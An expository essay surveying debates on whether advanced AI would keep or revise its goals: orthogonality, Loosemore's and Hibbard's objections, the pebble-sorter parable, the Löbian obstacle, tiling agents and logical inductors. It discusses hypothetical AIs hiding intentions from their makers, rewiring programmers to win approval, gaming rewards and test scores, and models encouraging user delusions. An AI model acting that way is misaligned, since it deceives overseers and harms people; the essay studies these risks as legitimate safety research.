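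Petersen could reply that this machine already has a definite goal, whereas his AI is still working out what its goal is. That makes it more plausible that the AI would consult its designers' intentions, which are an obvious guide to an unclear instruction. But it could also settle on whichever reading is easiest to satisfy. It will consider what its designers meant only if it already gives weight to their intentions, so the designers would have to build that in, as Yudkowsky tried to do with external reference semantics.

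An argument by the philosopher Michael Smith, which Julia Driver discusses in *Reading Parfit* (Kirchin, 2017), has similar trouble moving from oneself to others. Smith argues that an ideal agent must want not to interfere with its own ability, now or later, to gain knowledge and satisfy its desires. He thinks it would be arbitrary for the agent not to extend this to everyone whose abilities depend on what it does. Driver calls this the "really tricky part" of the argument. An agent could answer that it has a reason to treat its future self differently from a stranger, because its future self will carry out its plans and a stranger probably won't.

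### The coherent Caligula

Some philosophers in Kant's tradition, notably Christine Korsgaard, think that anyone who acts consistently enough must be ethical. In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) replied with the example of a Caligula who is thoroughly coherent but wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

Petersen grants that such a person seems possible, so he relies on the AI's beliefs about identity. But Caligula could accept those beliefs too. If he were convinced there was no deep difference between himself and his subjects, he could coherently want to suffer along with them. His goal is already definite, so he doesn't need to consult anyone else's goals to specify it.

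Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, is willing to accept this result. Like Street, he thinks that people's reasons depend on their own values, so Caligula may have no reason to stop. Barros draws on a theory of language in which "Caligula ought to stop" can be true when we say it and false when Caligula says it, because its truth depends partly on the speaker's values. This may explain how we can disagree with Caligula, but it doesn't suggest that he could reason his way to a better goal.

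Like Caligula, a machine with a precisely specified goal would have little left to work out about that goal. Petersen admits that his argument doesn't cover such a machine, though he is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a simple goal. Perhaps an agent's goal depends partly on the means available to it, in which case an agent with a vast range of means would have a complex goal.

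He estimates about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. His summary lists five claims that he thinks Bostrom should accept, then adds the claim about predecessors. If the six claims were independent and each had an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 30%. If the claim about predecessors had only a 20% chance and the others stayed at 82%, the result would be about 7%.

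### Totschnig's argument from validity

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, expects an advanced AI to question even a precisely specified goal. He argues that a goal's meaning and the agent's acceptance of it both depend on how the agent understands the world. He opposes what he calls "the finality argument", which he states in two ways. One is Gandhi's reasoning about the pill. The other is that only a higher goal could justify changing the final goal, and by definition there is no higher goal.

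Totschnig replies:

1. An AI as capable as a person would have a general understanding of the world, including its own construction and history.
2. It would therefore understand what goals are. In particular, it would know that a goal gets its authority from some value or principle that the goal is supposed to serve.
3. It would know that a goal without such a basis is irrelevant.
4. It would therefore pursue a goal only if the goal seemed valid according to values that it recognised.
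5. Which values it recognised would depend on its understanding of the world.

He considers this argument incontrovertible. It describes many human goals well. A manager usually wants to make more paperclips because the company needs money, and would stop if it lost money on every box.

But the second step assumes that every goal serves some further value. If that value also needs justification, the agent needs another value behind it, and so on without end. If it doesn't, the agent values something without further justification, which is what Bostrom means by a final goal. In that case, Totschnig has shown only that the AI might give up a goal that wasn't final, which Bostrom never denied.

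The AI might also understand that its goal has no justification and not care. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give the AI a motive to change it. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could explain very well why paperclips don't matter and still keep making them.

Totschnig doesn't claim to know where values come from. In earlier work, he considered four possible sources: the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. He concluded that, whichever is the true source, we should expect an AI to change its original goal. This is doubtful for at least the last one. If an agent's values come from its own will, and all it wants is paperclips, then its goal of making paperclips is valid.

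### Whether people change their final goals

People sometimes seem to change their final goals. Totschnig gives the example of someone who spends years on a political cause and then gives it up to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that she never had a well-defined final goal, only a mixture of motives left by evolution and society, and that a different motive became dominant. They think designers could build an AI without this flaw.

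Totschnig accepts that this is probably right in some cases, but he thinks people also reorient their lives because they change their minds about where value comes from. His example fits either explanation. The woman may have always wanted a family life and stopped suppressing the wish, or she may have decided that her reasons for the cause were bad. We would need to know much more about her to tell which. Even in the second case, a critic could still say that she judged the cause by some value she already had.

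That defence is too easy, because if every reasoned change of goal shows that the old goal wasn't final, no fact about people could count against the finality argument. The argument becomes true by definition, but only for agents that have a final goal in this strict sense. People and advanced AIs may not have one. The language models in the experiments on goal drift, for example, often failed to stick to the single goal that researchers had given them.

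Dung offers two other explanations for why people revise their goals when an AI might not. The first is that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This seems too narrow, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause that doesn't look like a means to satisfying another biological drive. The second is that training may determine an AI's final goals separately from its intelligence, even if the two are not separate in people. This is more promising because it depends on how designers train the AI, not on whether it resembles a person.

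Much of the dispute is about how closely AI will resemble people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against assuming that AI will be like us, and Totschnig objects that they assume it will be like today's machines. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on the debate, asks whether it is meaningful to look for the right human self-image to project onto future AI.

Coherence reasoning depends on the mixture of motives that defenders of the finality argument regard as a flaw. A person with several aims can use some of them to criticise another, which Caligula and the paperclip maker cannot do because each has only one. But this kind of reasoning can also make a person worse. Scrooge, for example, had already changed once before the story begins. When he was a young man, his fiancée, Belle, released him from their engagement because she saw that he had come to love money more than her.

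## Whether an intelligent agent would see that its goal is mistaken

Scrooge had other motives to turn to when he gave up money. Many people expect that a sufficiently intelligent machine could give up a foolish goal without other motives, simply by seeing that it was foolish. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued for years about one such case. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed building machines whose basic emotion was love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them.

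In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. By 2006 his example was a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces. He expected the machine to seem to work at first, while it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but to stop needing people once it could manufacture smiles.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the smiley-face story contradictory because it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks can learn the difference.

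### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two kinds of face apart. Any program can do that by comparing pixels. He worried about which kind the AI would count as a smile, because a picture contains no label marking it as a good example.

The difficulty arises even with very small pictures. If each picture has four pixels, each black or white, there are 16 possible pictures and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. After a trainer has labelled ten of the pictures, 64 of those ways agree with every label. Each unlabelled picture is a smile in 32 of them and a non-smile in the other 32. The learner has to choose among the 64 using something other than the labels, such as a preference for simple rules, and its choice may not match the trainer's.

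*Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky's longer treatment of the dispute, illustrates this with a story that may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network correctly sorted another 100 photographs they had held back, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it on its own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

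Hibbard complained about being linked with this experiment, and Yudkowsky replied that even a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake given the same photographs. That is plausible if the network had no other information. A system that also knew what armies do could guess that the army wanted it to detect tanks. But its training might still have taught it to respond to clouds, even though it knew that the army wanted something else.

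Better recognition of happiness might not help Hibbard's machine either. If it is rewarded for smiles and clearly understands the difference between smiling and being happy, it will know that people don't need to be happy for it to get its reward. *Magical Categories* suggests that even if the machine counted exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

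In 2004, Hibbard changed his proposal so that the machine would keep learning what happiness was, and people's agreement would reinforce its definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the machine would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" By 2014, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard was seeking safety through utility functions that express human values. He pointed out that an agent takes harmful actions of the kind Omohundro described only if they increase its expected utility. This makes safety depend on the agent's goal as well as its intelligence.

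### Loosemore's incoherent machine

In 2014 Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, developed Hibbard's complaint into a general argument. His main example was a warning by Gary Marcus that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore argued roughly as follows:

1. An AI intelligent enough to be unstoppable would understand its own limits. It would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that its programmers may have made mistakes.
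2. It concludes that the drips are the best way to make people happy. People are horrified, and its programmers tell it that the plan comes from a design error.
3. This is overwhelming evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
4. If it goes ahead anyway, it must be treating its conclusions as beyond doubt. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
5. The AI then knows that it is fallible but has to act as if it weren't, which is incoherent.
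6. An AI with this flaw would probably have made similar blunders throughout its development and never become superintelligent. If it did get that far, it would notice the flaw and recommend a safer design.

Loosemore stresses that the argument doesn't assume the AI shares human values. He accuses it only of inconsistency.

Loosemore also thinks designers could easily make an AI check its plans with them. Yudkowsky had objected that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check before acting would rewire anyone without checking first. This is a good question, and Nayebi's corrigible agent avoids the problem in much this way, by ranking waiting for a decision above its task. But that agent waits because its designers gave it the right priorities, and an AI without those priorities could be just as intelligent.

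Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013 with a phrase that became a slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care." A genie clever enough to grant any wish will understand what the wisher meant. But this understanding is part of its beliefs about the world, and it guides the genie's actions only if the genie's goal refers to what the wisher meant.

One of the first forum commenters on Loosemore's paper made the same point about a computer program. Suppose the programmers define benevolence by a formula, B001, and the AI discovers they would have preferred B002. The commenter asked why a machine programmed to maximise B001 would rewrite itself to maximise B002. Loosemore answered that this only repeated the view his paper had shown to be incoherent.

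The disagreement is about the third step, because a plan can be a mistake by one standard and not by another. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that its makers wanted people to have good lives, and sees a 0.1% chance that they meant the formula literally. The formula gives the drips 10 and good lives 4. If the makers wanted good lives, the drips are worth 0 and good lives 8.

| The AI's goal | Value of the drips | Value of good lives |
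|---|---|---|
| Whatever scores highest on the formula | 10 | 4 |
| Whatever its makers meant | 0.01 | 7.996 |

Both AIs have the same beliefs, including about what their makers meant. If people's protests raise the 99.9% to 99.99%, the values in the top row don't change, because they don't depend on what the makers meant.

The AI in the top row can accept that it might be wrong. If an engineer warned it that the drips would release too little dopamine, it would check, because that would affect the score. It can also agree that its programmers made a terrible mistake when they wrote the formula. That mistake is like the wrong setting on the thermostat, which measuring the temperature more accurately would not correct.

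This AI also wouldn't necessarily have blundered throughout its development. An AI that planned a route over a bridge despite a report that it had collapsed would fail at many tasks, and Loosemore is right that such an AI would be no great threat. The AI with the drips doesn't ignore any fact that affects whether its plan will succeed. If its makers' anger could stop the plan, it would take that into account too, perhaps by hiding its intentions.

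Loosemore has a stronger case if the designers supply the word "happiness" but no formula. Like Petersen's AI with its vague goal, the machine might then consult its makers, but only if they had built it to give weight to what they meant.

Bensinger also argued that programmers can't just write "do what we mean" and leave the details to the superintelligence, because they have to write the instruction while the AI is still too simple to understand it. By the time the AI could understand the instruction, it would already be pursuing whatever rough version they had managed to program, and would have no reason to replace that version.

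### Pebbles and nests

Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) imagines a species whose greatest passion is sorting pebbles into "correct" heaps. They all agree that heaps of 7 and 13 are correct and that a heap of 8 is absurd, but can't say why. A great leader once built a heap of 91, and his people took centuries to realise it was wrong. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 pebbles. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103.

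The reader can work out, though the sorters have not, that a heap is correct when its size is a prime number, one that no smaller number except 1 divides exactly. Neither 91 nor 1957 is prime, because 91 is 7 × 13 and 1957 is 19 × 103.

The sorters are now about to build AI. Some worry that it might prefer heaps of 8, but most find this ridiculous. They think that even an AI programmed to build heaps of 91 would become clever enough to see its mistake and change its goal to 101 or 103. Their experience supports this, since cleverer civilisations have made better heaps, and their nearest animal relatives manage only heaps of 2 or 3 and sometimes an incorrect 9. But every mind they have studied evolved alongside them, so they have no evidence about a mind that doesn't share their passion.

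One commenter objected that a superintelligence would immediately notice the prime numbers, so if the sorters told it to make correct heaps, it would never make one of 8. Another commenter asked the objector, who also knew that 8 was incorrect, whether they planned to spend their life sorting pebbles. The objection holds for an AI whose goal is to make whatever the sorters would call correct. The AI built to make heaps of 91 would also notice the prime numbers, but it would go on making heaps of 91.

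The parable shows that an agent can understand a standard perfectly without being moved by it, but not that human morality is such a standard. We find the sorters funny because we are sure that prime heaps don't matter. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong for every possible mind can enjoy the joke and still deny that human morality is like heap sorting. Some readers thought the story showed that the sorters' relativists are right that no heap is really correct.

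Yudkowsky has since given those readers a fuller answer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, describes birdlike aliens who feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. *Orthogonality*, part of the book's online supplement, continues their conversation. One bird says that "thirteen is correct, nine is incorrect" truly answers a question that their nature makes them ask. She says that aliens who build other nests don't disagree about the answer, because they never ask the question. Her companion hopes that a rich civilisation would spare a few stones for correct nests, since this would take almost none of its resources. She replies that they wouldn't care about it even a little.

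This avoids relativism, because thirteen stays correct whatever anyone thinks. But it still assumes that "correct" gets its meaning from what a particular species cares about. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain more generally that the book relies on vague theory illustrated by long parables.

The supplement also gives an argument that doesn't depend on birds. Someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family won't stop making them when they realise that cubes are boring. They can work out how to make as many as possible without caring about cubes. In principle, then, another mind could do the same calculations and act directly on the results. It might do very well in an ethics exam, but it would choose actions only by how many cubes they would produce.

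Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains how this argument could fail. A mind might be able to want cubes for their own sake only if some defect stopped it from seeing how pointless they were, and that defect might also limit its intelligence. The cube seller wouldn't need the defect, so in that case the two minds couldn't be equally capable.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon raised a related doubt in 2021. They stated the case for thinking that AI could destroy humanity like this:

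1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

They object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, including thinking about ethics. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. They argue that if the AI has general intelligence, it can also reflect on its goals and see that it shouldn't turn everyone into paperclips.

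Häggström replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, because an AI that is good enough at achieving its goals can escape human control. Defenders of the second premise had also said that they meant instrumental intelligence. Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* notes that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be better terms.

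Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent AI that plays Go. They ask why it should be able to realise that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström answers that the AI can consider the second claim, but that intelligence also helps an agent to reject false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "utility" means the number of games the AI wins, and that number stays the same, then killing everyone has zero utility. The second claim is therefore false, and a more intelligent AI is less likely to believe it.

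If "negative utility" means more suffering, the claim may be true, and the AI can accept it without changing its plans. Häggström thinks knowledge of ethics would reliably change those plans only if three disputed claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

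He admits that if the Tall Order is true, his defence of goal preservation is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. He is sceptical about the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out. If it had a 20% chance of being true, and would remove all the danger if true, the risk would fall by only a fifth.

An AI that discovered what morality requires and acted on it might still be dangerous. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible, which would give such an AI reason to replace us with matter arranged to feel pleasure more efficiently. He suggests a compromise in which the AI leaves us the Milky Way and converts the rest of the accessible universe.

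Some positions lie between the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an AI's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the AI reflects. The orthogonality thesis suggests that the goal could settle almost anywhere, and the Tall Order that it would always settle in the same place. If there are several places where it could settle, designers would need to start the AI near a good one.

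### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Dung examines the last part of the Tall Order, the link between moral knowledge and action. Moral internalism, in its strong form, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, so the argument for a moral superintelligence starts from views that many specialists hold.

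Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists don't deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and write excellent papers but feel no motivation to follow any of it. They say that such a professor isn't sincerely judging that anything is wrong, and may be using "wrong" only for what other people call wrong. They can say the same about a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" while turning everyone into paperclips, which Dung notes is "not comforting."

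The philosopher Peter Railton offers a different reason for hope. He cites evidence that people's moral learning and their learning about the rest of the world depend on each other, including the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If this is also true of machines, it might be hard to build a highly intelligent one that didn't respond to moral considerations. Dung points out that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give an AI a motive to change it. This objection is stronger against Müller and Cannon than against Railton, because responding to moral considerations could include acting on them.

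According to Dung, a successful objection would need to prove that a system can't acquire certain abilities without having particular goals. Current methods give some evidence against this. Developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward, and video-game programs have learned to go round in circles endlessly because this earned points. But it is unclear whether almost any reward could also produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* makes the related complaint that people defend the claim that intelligence and bad goals *can* go together, but then argue as if an AI's intelligence were almost no guide to its goals.

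### Machines that learn from human text

Language models now understand much of what people mean, including what they leave unsaid. In an example from *alignment is proven tractable*, a child asks where to find the farm their dog went to, and the model works out that it should tell the child to ask their parents. Loosemore had expected intelligent systems to weigh many weak clues at once, as neural networks do, instead of following instructions with rigid logic. Language models are closer in this respect to the machines he hoped for than to the ones he criticised.

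Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues that human concepts are more likely to shape language models' motives because the models learn from human writing first and so have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on. Developers can try to aim a model at honesty, a concept it already has, whereas evolution couldn't aim people directly at spreading their genes because until recently nobody had that concept.

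This weakens Bensinger's point about the order of events, since developers no longer have to specify a goal before the AI can understand it. It doesn't affect his distinction between knowing and caring, and Carlsmith grants that a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it. Later training still has to connect the concept to the model's behavior. If that training rewards answers that merely look honest, a model that understands the difference could learn to produce them, just as Hibbard's machine could learn to produce smiles.

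Yudkowsky and Soares think that present models already show a gap between knowing that something is harmful and avoiding it. Their example, in *AI-Induced Psychosis* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, begins with a Reddit user who described in April 2025 how their partner had come to believe, through conversations with ChatGPT, that he had "the answers to the universe". The thread received more than 1,500 replies, and the problem continued despite AI companies' efforts to stop it. A model that encourages a delusion may know that this is harmful, or it may have failed to recognise the delusion in the middle of a long conversation. Researchers could show the transcript to a fresh copy of the model and ask what was wrong. If the copy saw the problem at once, the original probably had the knowledge it needed but might not have applied it.

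Carlsmith also doubts that a safe AI needs exactly the right values. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it makes some mistakes that no person would. Similarly, an AI with strange motives might be safe enough if it followed instructions and consistently refused to seize power. Behaving this way would require much less than seeing which goals are worth having, but Carlsmith still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such behavior from machines more intelligent than we are.

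## Proving that one's future self can be trusted

Gandhi could refuse the murder pill because he knew what it did. A pill that doubled his intelligence would be harder to judge, since he couldn't foresee everything he might think of after taking it. An AI about to improve its own program faces the same difficulty. Even if it wants to keep its goal, it has to judge whether the rewritten agent will serve that goal.

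An agent can't decide whether to trust a more capable successor by predicting its every choice. A chess program that could predict every move of a stronger program would already play as well as that program. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, therefore wanted an agent to be able to approve a successor without knowing in advance what the successor would do. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that approves of successors like itself is called a "tiling" agent because its design repeats through time as a tile repeats across a floor.

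Researchers first studied agents that act only on what they can prove. According to Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), researchers started with logic because it already had good tools for reasoning about itself, while probability theory did not.

### What a system of proof can prove about itself

Let T be a set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check. Since arithmetic can represent statements as numbers, T can prove things about its own proofs. The symbols are:

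- T ⊢ P means that T proves the statement P, and T ⊬ P means that it doesn't.
- □P is the statement, inside T, that T proves P.
- ⊥ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and ¬ means "not".

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T can't prove its own consistency:

If T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥

Löb's theorem is more general. It concerns the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", which one might expect T to prove for every P. In fact, T proves it only for statements that it can prove anyway:

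If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P

The proof uses a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then P".

1. If T proves S, then T also proves □S, because it can check the proof. From S and □S it can prove P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □S → □P.
2. We are supposing that T ⊢ □P → P. Combining this with step 1 gives T ⊢ □S → P.
3. But □S → P is just what S means, so T proves S.
4. T can check that proof too, so it proves □S. By step 2, it then proves P.

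If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that T is consistent, so Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's.

The proof relies on only a few properties of □, which beliefs can also have. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like S about its own beliefs. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

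### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent's goal, G, is that a suspension bridge stays up. The agent performs an act *b* only if T proves *b* → G, which means "if I do *b*, the bridge stays up". It is considering whether to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

1. Before handing over, the agent has to prove that the bridge will stay up if it does.
2. It doesn't know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will perform *b* only if T proves *b* → G.
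3. To conclude that the bridge will stay up, it needs □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G) for every act that the successor might perform.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular act only if T proves *b* → G itself.
5. So the agent has to check every possible act in advance, which the Vingean principle was meant to avoid, or refuse to hand over.

This is the Löbian obstacle. One possible act is to cut the main cable. The agent can't dismiss this case by proving in T that T doesn't prove "if I cut the cable, the bridge stays up". An inconsistent T would prove every statement, so such a proof would also show that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent T can't prove its own consistency. If the designers instead gave T an axiom stating that everything T proves is true, including what it proves with the new axiom, T would prove that cutting the cable keeps the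 bridge up.

If an AI believes its programmers are reliable because they typed that they are, it has gained no evidence, but it hasn't contradicted itself. However, a logic that can prove all its own theorems are true can also prove every statement, including false ones.

The agent already relies on T for everything it does, yet it can't approve another agent that relies on T in the same way, even an exact copy. The obstacle therefore doesn't show that the successor is dangerous.

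### Weaker successors and postponed jobs

One solution is to give each successor a weaker logic. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can prove that T₄ is trustworthy, so it can approve a successor that uses T₄. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because no logic in the series has to prove its own trustworthiness.

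This limits the agent to five rewrites, because the agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor in this way. Designers could start at T₁₀₀₀, but the agent would still run out of levels, and each supposedly improved version would be able to prove a little less than the one before.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original agent then has to trust only the successor's conclusions about which acts are permissible, which is an easier problem. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite, as Lenat did with Eurisko, though this would rule out some improvements.

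Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of logical strength. But endless sequences of agents that trust one another can fail in another way, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox.

Suppose the agents' only goal is that someone presses a button at some time. One agent is in charge each day, and it leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. Monday's agent reasons about Tuesday's:

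1. Tuesday's agent will either press the button or leave it.
2. If it leaves it, it must have proved that a later agent will press it.
3. Whatever it proves is true.
4. So someone will press the button after Monday in either case, and Monday's agent can leave it alone.

Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on forever. Every agent proves that someone will press the button, but none of them presses it. The mistake is in step 3, which is the kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out.

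A sequence of agents with successively weaker logics does press the button, but only at the last moment. The agents using T₅ to T₁ each prove that a later agent will press it. The agent using T₀ has no weaker successor to rely on, so it presses the button itself. A deadline would have the same effect.

### Trust that falls short of certainty

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that thinks its successor is very probably right doesn't need a proof that the successor is always right. But its beliefs about its own beliefs must still be consistent, and this kind of self-reference can also produce paradoxes.

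An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign any probability to the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If it gives the sentence a probability below 50%, it knows that the sentence is true and should give it 100%. If it gives the sentence 50% or more, it knows that the sentence is false and should give it 0%.

Paul Christiano and colleagues (2013) showed that the paradox disappears if the agent knows its own probabilities to any precision short of exact. If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, the agent is certain that its probability for φ lies between *a* and *b*. It can assign the paradoxical sentence a probability of 50% while being certain only that this probability lies between 49% and 51%, or between 49.99% and 50.01%. Because it never learns whether the probability is just below 50%, it never has to revise it.

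Christiano and colleagues proved that such a set of beliefs exists, but no practical computer could calculate it. A later tool called a reflective oracle has a similar drawback. It lets an agent look up the output of any computation, including its own, so the agent can trust its successor only by predicting what the successor will do.

Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) found a method, which a computer can run in principle, for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Their "logical inductor" treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. Prices change as the inductor does more calculation. They must be set so that no trader following an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

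A logical inductor's probabilities act as prices, and no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. This condition makes the inductor trust its later beliefs. Suppose today's price for a statement about the digits of π is 0.5, but the inductor can already predict that the price will later be 0.9. A trader could buy now and sell later for a profit of 0.4. If such opportunities kept arising, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so in the long run the inductor stops offering them. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, conditional on its future probability for a statement being above 90%, the inductor's present probability for that statement is at least about 90%.

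The inductor can therefore rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet, which the agent looking after the bridge could not do. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because the trust is only approximate. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

Trusting one's later beliefs also differs from trusting one's later choices. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018) tried to derive the second from the first. The derivation requires the agent to trust its future self even on the supposition that it will follow some particular policy. The post calls this assumption "emphatically false in general" and leaves open whether logical inductors meet the special condition under which it would hold.

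### Tiling without proofs

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. They ask whether an agent would ever prefer to change its later choices. Many agents would, even if their goals never changed.

In their example, someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. But once the coin has landed heads, the agent gains nothing by paying, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it foresees this before the toss, it has a reason to rewrite itself as an agent that pays.

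Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless agents, which act as they would have wanted to commit to acting before they learned anything about their situation. Such an agent pays without rewriting itself. They prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers a plan that includes self-modification. The proof assumes the world responds only to what agents do, not to how they are programmed. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already fixed all its choices has no need to trust its later self.

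An agent that makes each choice separately may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, the expected value of pressing red is 0.8 × $5 = $4, and that of pressing green is 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, although it would do better to rewrite itself to press green both times.

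Their main theorem assumes that such problems don't arise. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but not what that rule will recommend, so the result respects the Vingean principle. However, each self-modification may change only one later choice, and the agent must estimate the value of that choice as well as if it already knew it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before choosing it.

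*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last requirement. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the agent's estimate is too low by at most 0.02, no self-modification will seem more than 0.02 better than its best alternative. Under further assumptions, the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. But a small average still allows an occasional serious error, and a single bad rewrite could destroy a goal. Demski and colleagues also note that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

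In a reply below *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports losing interest in the Löbian approach and preferring to prove that a whole system is safe rather than each of its actions. The post itself says Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, Demski's recent work models human science as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to study when the first should trust the second.

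### Evidence instead of proof

People go to sleep every night without proving that they will wake up with sound judgement, because having done so many times before is enough evidence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objected in 2014 that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, so people may not build agents that rely on proofs.

This is a strong objection to treating the Löbian obstacle as a practical barrier. Defenders of the research can reply that people wake up with the same brain they had before they slept. An agent's record is weaker evidence about a design that nobody has tried, and small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of damaging the goal, the goal has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. For a 99% chance, the risk in each rewrite would have to be about 0.001%. Confirming a risk that low would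 take a very large number of tests.

Tests also have limits in principle. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a program that must approve or reject every update an AI proposes to itself. They construct an update that first runs this program on the update itself, then performs badly if the program approves it and well if the program rejects it. So no such program can approve all real improvements and nothing else. This holds even if the program can decide partly at random and is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

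A program can check everything if the tests have a time limit and the AI proposes a limited number of updates, but the check guarantees only a better test score. Moser and colleagues prove that every update in a series can raise this score while making the AI worse. Suppose an AI can do 600 of 1,000 kinds of job, including 60 of the 100 that the tests cover. Each update teaches it one more tested job and makes it forget two untested ones. After 30 updates, it can do 90 of the 100 tested jobs but only 570 of the 1,000 overall.

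Moser and colleagues' first result also applies to proofs. A program that requires a proof will reject some improvements, while one that relies on tests may accept harmful changes. Which error is worse depends on whether anyone can undo a harmful change.

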